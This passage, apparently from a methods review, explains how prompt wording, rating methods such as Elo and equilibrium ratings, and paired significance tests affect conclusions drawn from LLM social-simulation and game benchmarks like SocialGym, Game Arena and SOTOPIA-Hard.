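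A prompt can change what a game seems to be about without changing its rules. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. A moralised version with the same payoffs offers a choice between cooperating fairly and exploiting the other person "for personal gain". A player might reasonably behave differently in the two versions, so a change in the results doesn't necessarily mean the measurement is flawed.

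Researchers can disagree about whether a change to a prompt alters only its format or also its meaning. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote one character description as prose, as a list and as a table, and they treat the three as equivalent. But the prose ends with "while staying competitive", whereas the list has a separate line, "Stay strategic and competitive". This difference could be mere formatting or a stronger instruction to compete. The paper's reporting form, the Social Simulation Audit Card, classes the format as irrelevant to a claim about cooperation and the framing of the game as relevant.

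### The Prisoner's Dilemma experiments

Ye and colleagues had models play the Prisoner's Dilemma for ten rounds, with these points in each round:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Model cooperates | 3 for each | 0 for the model, 5 for the other |
| Model defects | 5 for the model, 0 for the other | 1 for each |

They tested one model from each of four families (DeepSeek-v3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5). Each model played against a copy of itself with the same prompt, and against four fixed strategies: always cooperate, always defect, choose at random, and tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then repeats the opponent's last move. They varied one text at a time, with 30 runs per condition at a temperature of 0.3. They used three formats for the character description and three framings of the rules (standard, moralised and one about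 risk). The history came in four formats, as a table or as sentences, each with or without summary statistics.

The next table shows how much the share of cooperative moves changed in self-play, in percentage points. Changes marked "n.s." were not statistically significant.

| Change in wording | GPT-5.2 | Claude | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description: prose to list | −75.2 | −77.7 | −35.7 | −1.3 |
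| Description: prose to table | −1.2 (n.s.) | −14.3 | −36.0 | −7.7 |
| Rules: standard to moralised | +19.3 | +0.8 (n.s.) | −9.0 (n.s.) | +2.2 |
| Rules: standard to risk | +4.7 (n.s.) | +3.3 | −7.5 (n.s.) | −6.7 |
| History: largest gap between formats | 6.2 | 2.7 (n.s.) | 13.8 (n.s.) | 1.0 (n.s.) |

Claude's cooperation fell by 77.7 points when a list replaced the prose, the largest shift. GPT-5.2's cooperation fell from 98.2% to 23.0% with the same change, but stayed at about 97% with the table. The line about staying competitive appears in both the list and the table, so it can't explain GPT-5.2's drop on its own. DeepSeek's cooperation didn't change when the researchers added summary statistics to a history written in sentences.

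The risk framing is odd because it describes cooperation as the safer choice. In a single round, a player may get nothing by cooperating but always gets at least 1 point by defecting. The description makes more sense over ten rounds, where defecting can provoke retaliation.

The results also contain an unplanned wording effect. The moralised rules raised GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by 19.3 points, so its rate with the standard rules was at most 80.7%. In the experiment on character descriptions, it cooperated in 98.2% of moves with the same prose description and the usual names for the moves, which is at least 17.5 points higher. One possible reason is that the standard rules end with an explicit goal of maximising total points, whereas the other prompt asks for "a reasonable action".

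The same team had published some results from these settings in May, in the position paper *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026). It reported a 76-point drop for GPT-5.2 and found that the format of the history mattered little, with most effects on cooperation below 10 points. The later paper's results are consistent with this, although Gemini's varied so much between runs that even a gap of 13.8 points could be chance. Because the two papers share their settings, they do not independently confirm each other.

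### Larger in self-play for some models, smaller for others

A wording might matter more when two models react to each other. Ye and colleagues measure this as:

amplification = |change in self-play| − average of |change against each fixed strategy|

The bars mean that the sign of each change is ignored, so that a rise against one strategy doesn't cancel a fall against another. These are the results for the character descriptions, in percentage points:

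| Model | Prose to list: fixed strategies | Prose to list: self-play | Amplification | Prose to table: fixed strategies | Prose to table: self-play | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27 | 75 | +48 | 59 | 1 | −58 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32 | 78 | +46 | 43 | 14 | −29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 | 36 | +29 | 7 | 36 | +29 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 10 | 1 | −9 | 6 | 8 | +2 (n.s.) |

Ye and colleagues emphasise the change from prose to list, where amplification is positive for three models and negative for DeepSeek. But for GPT-5.2 and Claude the sign reverses with the table, so the sign depends on the pair of wordings as well as the model. Across all 12 pairs of wordings and four models, the effect of changing the wording was larger in self-play in 9 of 48 cases, smaller in 15 and not clearly different in 24.

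The experiments don't establish why, but the structure of the game suggests an explanation. A copy that defects gives the other copy a reason to defect too, so a small change in behavior can end cooperation for the rest of the game. Of the fixed strategies, only tit-for-tat responds to defection this way. The effect shrinks when both wordings lead to the same stable pattern. Two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperate almost all the time with either the prose or the table, so there is almost no difference to measure. DeepSeek's self-play also barely changed between prose and list.

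One version of the prompt describes the opponent as a fixed policy and the other as a model "with the same prompt framing", so the amplification measure mixes the effect of interaction with the effect of this information. The position paper reports that GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 points more per round with the table than with the prose when it played the strategy that always cooperates. This means it defected in every round with the table, for 5 points, and cooperated in every round with the prose, for 3. But with the same table, it nearly always cooperated with its copy. There is no history to react to in the first round, so the difference must start with the prompt.

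A second simulation in the later paper shows that the same change in wording can also have opposite effects on different models. One hundred agents discussed AI regulation on a social network for 15 rounds. Changing the agents' profiles from a list to prose raised the share of replies and reposts directed at agents with other views by 5.2 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and lowered it by 7.4 points for DeepSeek-v4-flash.

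### Does rewording change the order of models?

Rewording the prompt did not remove a large difference between two models in a public goods game. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model play the game for 15 rounds. Each round, every player receives 20 tokens and can put some into a common pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally among the group. If all seven are in one group, a player gets back only 1.6 / 7 ≈ 0.23 tokens for each token contributed, so a player earns the most by keeping everything, although the group earns the most if everyone contributes. Players can also choose between a group that allows rewards and punishments and one that doesn't.

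The reworded version presented the game as a "community project initiative" with an "Independent" and an "Accountable" group. The researchers tested it on two models that had behaved very differently. Free-riding here means contributing 5 tokens or fewer.

| | Llama-3.3-70B | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Free-riding, original wording (five runs) | 0% | 69.3% |
| Free-riding, narrative wording (one run) | 0% | 45.7% |

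Llama's average contribution hardly moved, from 18.71 to 18.79 tokens. o1-mini free-rode less but remained far less cooperative than Llama. The reworded game was run only once, so an unknown share of o1-mini's 23.6-point drop could be chance. The run's 105 decisions are not independent observations, because the players react to one another. The narrative also includes a request for players to think about "the community's overall success", which makes it closer to a new framing than a paraphrase.

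This test can't show whether more similar models would keep their order. In the main experiment, o1-preview free-rode in 51.4% of decisions, which is between o1-mini's two figures, but the researchers didn't test o1-preview with the narrative.

Some paraphrases have no detectable effect. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports rewriting 262 short dilemmas, such as whether to shelter a dog or a watercolour from the rain first, and keeping only the rewrites that two judges accepted. None of the four models reliably changed its choices. But these dilemmas are not interactive, so there was no partner whose reactions could enlarge a small difference.

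The closest case to a reordered social leaderboard comes from Kuhn poker, a two-player, three-card game in which bluffing matters. *MEMO* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the ranking of models changed across five nearly equivalent prompts. Some of the change may be noise between runs, which was large in the paper's other experiments. With the default prompt, the standard deviation of GPT-4o-mini's win rate between runs averaged 44.9% of its mean across five games.

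The Prisoner's Dilemma results show how easily a ranking could change. A model that cooperates in, say, 60% of moves in either format would rank below GPT-5.2 with the prose description and above it with the list. However, there doesn't seem to be a published test that rewords the prompts of an established social benchmark, such as SOTOPIA or tau-bench, and recalculates its leaderboard. It is therefore still unclear whether rewording alone would change the order of models on such a benchmark.

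### Estimating the variance from wording

Researchers have studied the wording of judge prompts more systematically. Subasic and colleagues gave five judge models five versions of each prompt, at a temperature close to 0. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for complete agreement. Repeating an identical prompt gave a kappa of 0.89, but changing the wording lowered the average to 0.40 over eight kinds of judgement. Repeating an identical prompt at a temperature of 0.7 gave 0.39, so rewording changed the verdicts about as much as random sampling at that temperature did. They also report that rewording reversed the order of models in some settings, though their judges scored answers and summaries, not whole social episodes.

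Messing estimates how much such differences add to the error of an average. The method starts with a small pilot in which every test item meets every wording and every judge. A mixed-effects model then separates the variance of the wording itself from its interactions with items and judges. For a benchmark with W wordings, the main contributions are:

variance from wording = V(wording) / W + V(item × wording) / (items × W) + V(wording × judge) / (judges × W)

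Adding items shrinks only the middle term. If the benchmark uses one wording and one judge, running more episodes does not reduce the other two terms. The pilot also needs to include several models to test whether the wording affects their ranking.

In Messing's safety benchmark, the wording had little effect by itself, but the interaction between wording and judge accounted for 12.4% of the variance. A phrase that made one judge stricter didn't have the same effect on another. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test without a judge, accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings, and all the prompt terms together accounted for 2.7% of the variance.

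Messing excluded a fifth MMLU prompt because it left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many of its responses were cut off. Scoring those responses as wrong would have raised the share of the prompt terms to 70%. An estimate of prompt variance therefore depends heavily on which prompts count as equivalent, and researchers should decide that before they see the scores.

### Averaging over wordings or choosing the best

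Suppose that changing the wording moves a model's success rate up or down with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points (an invented figure), and that the shifts follow a normal distribution. If the claim is about performance over all reasonable wordings, the average and the best score behave very differently:

| Wordings tried | Typical error of the average | Average overstatement by the best score |
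|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 / √5 = 1.3 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 3 / √20 = 0.7 | 5.6 |

Testing more wordings makes the average score more accurate but inflates the best score further. If a developer tried 20 prompts and reported only the best score, its model would gain 5.6 points over an equally able model tested with one prompt. Messing simulated a similar selection with data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. Reporting the best of 27 variants of a model raised its Elo rating by an expected 56 points with one judge model and one wording, 46 with five wordings, and 32 with five wordings and three judges.

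Choosing the best prompt can make sense if the claim is about what a model can do with a prompt tuned for it. Xie and colleagues raised GPT-4o-mini's average win rate from 25.1% to 49.5% by adding advice that the model had drawn from earlier games, which is a much bigger change than rephrasing the prompt. They developed the prompts in self-play and tested them against other models, so a prompt could not be chosen just because it was lucky in the test games. A fair ranking would also need the same tuning effort for every model.

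Averaging over wordings of the players' prompts need not require more episodes, because the wordings can rotate over the five pairings of a SOTOPIA-Hard scenario, as judges can. Varying the judge prompt costs more if the judge has to score every transcript with all five prompts. Subasic and colleagues found that selective averaging achieved 86% of the full gain in robustness at about twice the cost of a single prompt, instead of five times.

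## Ratings and rankings computed from games

A game with a clear winner produces wins and losses instead of scores, and researchers have to turn these into a ranking. Rating methods do this and, unlike plain win rates, correct for the strength of the opponents.

### From wins to ratings

The Bradley-Terry model, from 1952, gives every player a strength and assumes that A beats B with probability (strength of A) / (strength of A + strength of B). The Elo scale expresses the same idea as a difference between two ratings:

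probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

If A wins 15 of 20 games against B, its odds of winning are 3 to 1, which correspond to a rating lead of 400 × log₁₀(3) = 191 points. Only rating differences affect the predicted odds, so the average rating is arbitrary (1000 in SocialGym).

With more than two players, there is usually no set of ratings that fits every pair exactly, so software looks for the ratings that make the full set of results most probable. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows that, with these ratings, each player's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. SocialGym (He and colleagues) fits its ratings this way, counting a tie as half a win, and adds a small penalty that pulls ratings towards 1000 when there are few results.

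### Updating after every game

Other benchmarks update the ratings after each game, as chess federations do. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLMsPark*, rated language models in games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Every model starts at 1000, and after each game its rating changes as follows:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. The Elo formula gives the expected result, and K, which is 32 in LLMsPark, limits how far one game can move a rating. If two models with 1000 points each play and one wins, it gains 32 × (1 − 0.5) = 16 points and the other loses 16.

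With this method, the order of the games affects the ratings. Suppose that A and B start with equal ratings and play 20 games, of which A wins the first ten and B the last ten. A ends at 935 and B at 1065, although each won half. If B had won the first ten instead, A would lead by the same 130 points. Fitting all 20 games at once gives them equal ratings.

Elo gives recent games more weight, which makes sense for chess players because their skill changes over time. The skill of a model with fixed parameters doesn't change, so the order of its games reflects only how they were scheduled. Elo ratings also keep fluctuating however many games are played. With K = 32, if a model repeatedly played an equally strong opponent whose rating was fixed, its rating would vary around its true value with a standard deviation of about 53 points.

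### How many games a lead needs

GPT-5-mini leads SocialGym with 1122 points, and GPT-4o is second with 1066. A 56-point gap implies that GPT-5-mini wins 1 / (1 + 10^(−56/400)) = 58% of their games. The number of games needed to distinguish a win rate p from 50% is about:

games = [1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% *power*, meaning it detects a real difference of this size 80% of the time. For a 58% win rate, the test needs about 300 independent games with no ties.

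| Rating gap | Expected win rate | Games needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% | 9,500 |
| 25 | 53.6% | 1,500 |
| 56 | 58.0% | 300 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 98 |
| 200 | 76.0% | 27 |

Further down SocialGym's table, Gemma3-4B and Qwen3-4B are 2 points apart, and separating them through direct games alone would take more than 200,000 games. A tournament can separate them with fewer direct games because results against shared opponents also help rank both models.

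### Several results from one game

A game with more than two players gives several pairwise results. In SocialGym's team games, He and colleagues count one result for every pair of opposing players. In Werewolf, two werewolves and four villagers yield 2 × 4 = 8 results per game. But each team is a single model that wins or loses as a whole, so these are eight copies of one comparison. Treating them as independent would make the standard error too small by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

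Free-for-all games have a milder version of the problem. Six players in Survivor form 15 pairs, but if A outscores B and B outscores C, A must also outscore C.

SocialGym's schedule implies that the 405 direct pairwise results between GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o come from roughly 240 games, and that 198 of them come from only 36 team games. Having more than the 300 results needed may therefore not be enough. The published confidence intervals are probably too narrow because they were computed by resampling pairwise results instead of whole games. Better evidence for GPT-5-mini's lead is that the two models came first and second in every half of the data that He and colleagues tried.

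### SocialGym's tournament

Each of the ten models played all 22 games in every role, for 4,588 episodes in total. In two-player and team games, each pair met six times per game, with the sides balanced. In free-for-all games, a different model took each seat, and all pairs played together about equally often. Eighteen of the games are competitive and count towards the ratings.

Besides finding that a random fifth of the episodes nearly reproduced the overall order, He and colleagues estimated the ranking's reliability. They split the episodes at random into two halves, rated the models on each half and correlated the two rankings. This understates how reliable the full tournament is, because each half has only half the data. The Spearman-Brown formula corrects for this:

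reliability of the full data = 2r / (1 + r), where r is the correlation between the halves

The formula works because halving the data doubles the noise variance. If V is the variance of real differences between models and N is the noise variance in the full data, the correlation between halves is V / (V + 2N). The formula converts this to V / (V + N), the share of the full data's variance that comes from real differences between models. For example, a correlation of 0.94 between halves becomes a reliability of 0.97, which is SocialGym's overall figure.

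Reliability also helps distinguish noise from real differences between games. If a family of games measures the same ability as the overall ranking, but less precisely, its correlation with that ranking should be close to the square root of its reliability. The table compares this expected correlation with the actual one.

| Family | Competitive games | Reliability | Expected correlation with overall ranking | Actual correlation |
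|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-role (such as Werewolf) | 6 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Social strategy (such as Survivor) | 2 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Normal-form (such as Prisoner's Dilemma) | 4 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| Bluffing (such as Liar's Dice) | 4 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.47 |
| Economic (such as Bargaining) | 2 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.04 |

The social strategy ranking is unreliable, and noise is enough to explain why it differs from the overall ranking. The economic ranking is somewhat more reliable but barely agrees with the overall ranking. Correlations across ten models are imprecise, but noise alone would rarely reduce a correlation from 0.82 to 0.04. The economic games clearly separate GPT-5-mini from the other nine models, but they don't establish a precise order among those nine, which are within 64 points of each other.

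### How much each game counts

Hidden-role games make up 43% of the competitive episodes, which partly explains why they agree so well with the overall ranking. But the rating formula counts pairwise results, not episodes, and a game of Survivor contributes 15 of these while a Prisoner's Dilemma contributes one. The player counts and schedule imply these shares:

| Family | Share of episodes | Share of pairwise results |
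|---|---|---|
| Hidden-role | 43% | 48% |
| Social strategy | 6% | 19% |
| Bluffing | 16% | 16% |
| Normal-form | 24% | 10% |
| Economic | 11% | 6% |

Social strategy, the least reliable family, therefore has a weight about three times its share of episodes. The order of the models doesn't depend much on this weighting, since an equal-weight average of the five families correlates with the overall ranking at 0.96.

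Individual comparisons can change much more. Gemma3-27B is 64 points ahead of Gemma3-4B overall, but giving their ratings in the five game families equal weight reduces the lead to 15 points. The smaller model is ahead by 65 points in bluffing games and 55 in normal-form games, but behind by 150 in hidden-role games. Someone choosing a model for price negotiation might reasonably ignore the hidden-role games.

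Qwen3-1.7B ranked last overall but came first in three games: Sheriff of Nottingham, Insider and the Minority Game. Not all of these wins reflect skill. In Insider, a group has to guess a secret word and then find the one member who already knew it. Qwen3-1.7B's citizens asked such poor questions that the insider usually had to say the word, which made the insider easy to catch. In the Minority Game, where players try to choose the less popular option, no strategy can beat random choices by much. But in Sheriff, Qwen3-1.7B did well by inspecting 84% of the bags that came with a bribe, most of which hid contraband.

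### Game Arena's Werewolf ranking

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan et al., 2026) ranked eight models on 31,472 games of Werewolf. Each game has eight players: two werewolves, a seer who can learn one player's role each night, a doctor who can protect someone, and four ordinary villagers. Under the usual rules, the seer could reveal itself at once and rely on the doctor's protection every night, and the villagers' team won 73.4% of test games in which Gemini 3 Pro played every seat. After the researchers banned repeated protection and made some smaller changes, the team's win rate fell to 56.7%.

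Even with these rules, a win depends on the role and the teammates as well as the model. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues argue that Elo mixes these influences together, because its designers had two equal opponents in mind. They instead use a game-theoretic method from Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It treats the evaluation itself as a game with three imaginary players:

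1. Two of them each pick a model, and the third picks a role.
2. Each model-picker earns its model's win rate in that role minus the other model's.
3. The role-picker earns the size of the gap, so it prefers roles that separate the models.
4. Software finds an *equilibrium*, a distribution of picks from which no player gains by deviating alone. Of the many possible equilibria, it takes the one that spreads its picks most widely.
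5. A model's rating is its average result against the models and roles in the equilibrium.

Comparing models only within the same role removes the role's advantage and lets the researchers split each rating into contributions from the four roles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, for example, lost points as the seer, who has to share private information without attracting suspicion. GPT-5 mini lost points in every role. The method shrinks the gaps between models in roles with noisy win rates, so that the role-picker doesn't favour a role because of luck alone.

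The next table shows these ratings beside Elo ratings that the researchers computed from pairwise results. The 95% intervals come from resampling whole games 1,000 times, which keeps results from the same game together.

| Model | Equilibrium rating, % (95% interval) | Elo (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.10 (−0.01 to 0.21) | 151 (144 to 160) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.36 (−0.67 to −0.05) | 124 (116 to 132) |
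| GPT-5.2 | −1.12 (−1.72 to −0.52) | 122 (115 to 130) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.31 (−1.98 to −0.64) | 110 (103 to 119) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −3.67 (−4.33 to −3.01) | 96 (89 to 105) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | −5.23 (−6.05 to −4.41) | 50 (43 to 59) |
| Grok 4 | −5.28 (−6.17 to −4.39) | 39 (33 to 48) |
| GPT-5 mini | −6.78 (−7.93 to −5.63) | 0 (fixed) |

Both methods give the same order. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues report that the equilibrium ratings separate the best models more clearly than two other methods for rating teams. But Elo separates the two Gemini models just as well in this table, so the main benefit of the equilibrium ratings here is the breakdown by role.

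GPT-5 mini comes last here but first in SocialGym, where the strongest other entrant was GPT-4o. Both results can hold because a rating only compares a model with the others in its tournament, and the rules also differ. Success at Werewolf doesn't carry over to every game either. Gemini 3 Pro also had the highest chess rating but lost money at poker, where GPT-5.2 won the most. Game Arena publishes a separate ranking for each game, which avoids having to choose how much weight each game gets.

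### When results go in a circle

Suppose that among models A, B and C, A beats B in 70% of games, B beats C in 70% and C beats A in 70%, as in a noisy version of rock-paper-scissors. Every model wins half its games overall, so all three get the same rating, and the Elo formula predicts 50% for every pairing. The prediction is wrong for all three pairs, and more games would not correct it, because a single rating per model cannot represent results that form a cycle.

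Balduzzi and colleagues found such a circle among three Go programs. Two were versions of AlphaGo, one with a value network, which estimates who is winning, and one with a policy network, which suggests moves. The third was Zen. The table shows how often the first program in each pair won, along with predictions from Elo and mElo. mElo is their extension of Elo that gives each player extra numbers to describe such match-ups.

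| Pair | Actual | Elo | mElo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo predicts the wrong winner in two of the three pairs. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) lists several video games with cyclic results, including StarCraft II and Dota 2.

Combining games can also produce a circle, even when each game has a clear order. Suppose one game ranks three models A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Then A beats B in two of the three games, B beats C in two, and C beats A in two.

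Some circles, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, are noise. If three models are equally good and each pair's winner is a coin flip, the results form a circle a quarter of the time. In Game Arena's Werewolf data, random samples of 1,000 games contained about two circles on average, but the full 31,472 games contained none. A benchmark with a few dozen games per pair is therefore likely to show some circles even if the models have a clear order.

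### What an equilibrium reports instead

When programs really do beat each other in a circle, an equilibrium gives a different kind of answer, a mixture of programs. If two people each secretly choose one of the three Go programs to play against the other's choice, the safest plan is to choose the value version 62.5% of the time, the policy version 12.5% and Zen 25%. None of the three can win more than half its games against this mixture. The policy version, for instance, wins 0.625 × 30% + 0.125 × 50% + 0.25 × 100% = 50%.

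All three programs therefore tie for first place, whereas Elo ranks the policy version first, even though that version loses 70% of its games against the value version. *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) builds on this idea and reports a set of winners for each kind of task instead of a single ranking.

Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, object to Nash averaging, the equilibrium method that Balduzzi and colleagues proposed. When the method weights tasks as well as models, it can base the ranking on a handful of tasks and ignore the rest. It also requires scores that are comparable across tasks, and its results can change a lot with the set of models. They prefer voting methods, which treat each game or task as a voter and need only know which of two models did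 better on it. One of these, *maximal lotteries*, uses the vote margins between models to find an equilibrium like the one for the Go programs.

### Duplicate models and duplicate games

Leaderboards often contain several versions of nearly the same model. These duplicates wouldn't bias the ratings if all results fitted the Elo formula exactly, but when models beat each other in a circle, duplicates can give one model a lead it wouldn't otherwise have. If a second copy of B joins the noisy rock-paper-scissors example above, A has two opponents it usually beats, and C has two it usually loses to. Refitting the ratings then puts A about 70 points above C, which predicts that A wins 60% of their games, although C actually wins 70%.

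Duplicates can also distort ratings when the agents don't beat each other in a circle. In an example from Lanctot and colleagues, A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% and A beats C 90%. With ten copies of B, Elo predicts that A beats C only 63% of the time, because the many close games against B outweigh the one lopsided pairing.

| Method | Effect of a duplicate model | Effect of a duplicate game |
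|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | Can change the order | Can change the order |
| Elo and Bradley-Terry | Can change the order if the results don't fit the formula | Can change the order |
| Copeland's method (count the rivals each model beats) | Can change the order | Can change the order |
| Ranked pairs (accept the clearest results first, skip any that would complete a circle) | None | Can change the order |
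| Maximal lotteries | None: copies share one model's weight | Can change the order |
| Nash averaging | None | None |
| Liu and colleagues' equilibrium ratings | None | None |

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of duplicate tasks on rankings of 17 chatbots, starting with 500 prompts and adding copies of those on which the leading model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, did badly. After 250 additions, the model had fallen well down the Elo ranking, but it was still first in their equilibrium ranking after 500. This resistance to duplicates depends on how the software chooses among the possible equilibria. The usual rule, maximum entropy, starts by spreading weight evenly over all options, so ten copies of an option together get ten times the weight of a single option. Liu and colleagues replace it with a version that accounts for copies. Game Arena describes its rule only as maximum entropy, so duplicates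 could affect its ratings if it uses the usual version.

Researchers disagree about whether duplicate games should count. Lanctot and colleagues want them to, because otherwise evaluators cannot give important tasks more weight. Liu and colleagues worry about how developers will respond. In their simulation, developers who optimized for Elo ratings kept improving the skills that the prompts over-represented and neglected the others. Their argument is strongest for open platforms, where anyone can submit a hundred similar prompts. In a fixed collection such as SocialGym, the designers can choose the weights themselves, but then including six hidden-role games is a decision about which social skills matter, and readers need to know about it.

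## Testing whether one system beats another

When episodes receive scores instead of wins and losses, researchers usually compare two systems by subtracting one average from the other. They then need to know whether chance could have produced the difference. Gong and colleagues publish intervals both for each method's average and for TACT's lead over each rival. These are some of their goal completion results on SOTOPIA-Hard:

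| | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| TACT | 4.37 | 3.00 to 5.80 |
| SFT+SDPO | 3.54 | 2.33 to 4.91 |
| Untrained model | 3.46 | 2.26 to 4.83 |
| TACT minus SFT+SDPO | +0.83 | 0.16 to 1.70 |
| TACT minus untrained model | +0.91 | −0.04 to 1.94 |

SFT+SDPO is the same small model, trained first on example conversations and then with SDPO. Its interval and TACT's overlap for most of their length, but the interval for the difference between the two excludes zero.

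### Why overlapping intervals don't settle a comparison

When two systems play the same scenarios, subtracting one score from the other cancels the difficulty they share, so the difference can be much more certain than either average. Miller gives the standard error (SE) of this paired difference:

SE(A − B) = √[SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2 × r × SE(A) × SE(B)]

Here r is the correlation between the two systems' scores. The intervals in the table imply standard errors of about 0.71 for TACT and 0.66 for SFT+SDPO. If r were 0, the difference would have a standard error of 0.97 and an interval from −1.1 to 2.7. The published interval for the difference implies a standard error of 0.39, which corresponds to an r of about 0.84. Without pairing, the same precision would require about 85 scenarios instead of 14.

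Requiring that two systems' 95% confidence intervals not overlap is too strict a test, even when the systems were tested on separate scenarios. If both averages have the same standard error, the intervals stop overlapping when the averages are 3.92 standard errors apart, but a gap of 2.77 standard errors is enough for significance at the 5% level.

TACT's lead over the untrained model is larger than its lead over SFT+SDPO, but it is inconclusive because it varies more between scenarios. The interval includes both no lead and a lead of nearly two points, so the result does not show that training made no difference.

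### Three tests for grouped episodes

Episodes that share a scenario are not independent, so the tests below all average the paired differences within each scenario and treat the scenario as the unit of analysis. Suppose six scenarios have average differences of +2.0, +1.6, +1.2, +0.8, +0.8 and −0.4, with a mean of 1.0.

The *paired t-test* divides this mean by its standard error. The six differences have a standard deviation of 0.83, so the standard error is 0.83 / √6 = 0.34 and the ratio is 2.95. For a t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of scenarios, this ratio gives a *p-value* of 0.03, which is the probability of a ratio at least this far from zero if the true average difference were zero. The test assumes that the scenarios are independent and the differences are normally distributed, though normality matters less as scenarios are added.

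The *sign-flip permutation test* replaces the normal distribution with a simpler idea. If the two systems were interchangeable, each "A minus B" could just as easily have been "B minus A". *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) describes the steps:

1. Compute the mean of the real differences.
2. Give each difference a random sign, plus or minus, and compute the mean again.
3. Repeat the second step P times.
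4. Count the random means that are at least as far from zero as the real one, add 1, and divide by P + 1.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that adding 1 prevents a p-value of exactly zero, which no finite number of draws could justify. With six scenarios there are only 2⁶ = 64 patterns of signs, so a program can check them all. Four of them give a mean at least as far from zero as 1.0, so the p-value is 4 / 64 = 0.06. With five scenarios the smallest possible p-value is 2 / 32, or 0.06, so the test could never reach the 5% level. With 14 scenarios there are 16,384 patterns, more than enough to reach that level. The test assumes that the differences would be symmetric around zero if neither system were better.

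The *paired bootstrap* works like the bootstrap for a single average, but it computes an average difference instead of an average score from each random draw of scenarios. It assumes that the scenarios are independent and represent the population well, but not that the differences are normally distributed or symmetric. In the example, it gives an interval of roughly 0.4 to 1.6, while the t-distribution gives 0.1 to 1.9.

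The lead therefore looks secure under the bootstrap, is just significant under the t-test, and falls just short of significance under the sign-flip test. *When +1% Is Not Enough* recommends claiming an improvement only if a bootstrap interval corrected for bias and skew lies above zero and the sign-flip p-value is below 0.05. This example fails the sign-flip criterion.

TACT's lead over SFT+SDPO may be a similar case. Gong and colleagues used a paired bootstrap over 14 scenarios, which tends to give intervals that are slightly too narrow. Approximating a t-test from their interval gives a p-value of about 0.06. The t-test doesn't account for the interval being lopsided, so a firm answer would require the scenario-level data.

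The choice of unit, scenario or episode, can matter more than the choice of test. Yu and colleagues report p < 0.05 from a paired t-test for Sotopia-RL's lead over other models, but their table captions don't say which unit they paired. On SOTOPIA-Hard, Sotopia-RL leads GPT-4o by 0.20. With 14 scenario averages, this lead is significant only if its standard error is below 0.20 / 2.16 = 0.09. The corresponding standard errors in Gong and colleagues' table are between 0.32 and 0.51. Yu and colleagues used twice as many pairings and a different judge, which might reduce the error, but probably not to below 0.09. The result would be easier to explain if they counted 140 episodes as independent pairs.

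A mixed-effects model, like those fitted to the EVA-Bench data, can also test the difference. In a balanced design like SOTOPIA-Hard, it normally gives the same answer as the scenario-level t-test. It is worth the extra work when some episodes are missing or scenarios have different numbers of episodes, and Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) recommend it for this case in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*. It also helps when the data include many partners or judges and the claim is meant to cover new ones.

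### What 14 scenarios can detect

Before running a comparison, researchers can calculate the smallest difference it would probably detect. For 80% power at the 5% significance level, this is about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84).

TACT's interval for the difference from the untrained model implies a standard error of about 0.51 points. The 14 hard scenarios can therefore reliably detect only differences of at least about 1.4 points, or about 1.6 after allowing for the small sample. The next table applies the same calculation to other differences.

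| True difference | Chance of detecting it with 14 scenarios | Scenarios needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 7% | About 450 |
| 0.5 | 17% | About 113 |
| 1.0 | 50% | About 28 |
| 1.4 | 80% | About 14 |

Low power also exaggerates the results that reach significance. An estimate in TACT's favour must be at least 1.96 × 0.51 = 1.0 to count as significant, so if TACT's true lead were 0.5, every significant one would be at least twice the true lead. The full benchmark has 90 scenarios and much smaller standard errors for TACT's leads, between 0.14 and 0.18, so it can detect differences of about 0.4 to 0.5.

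Miller's formula for the number of independent questions, n, shows how repeated runs help:

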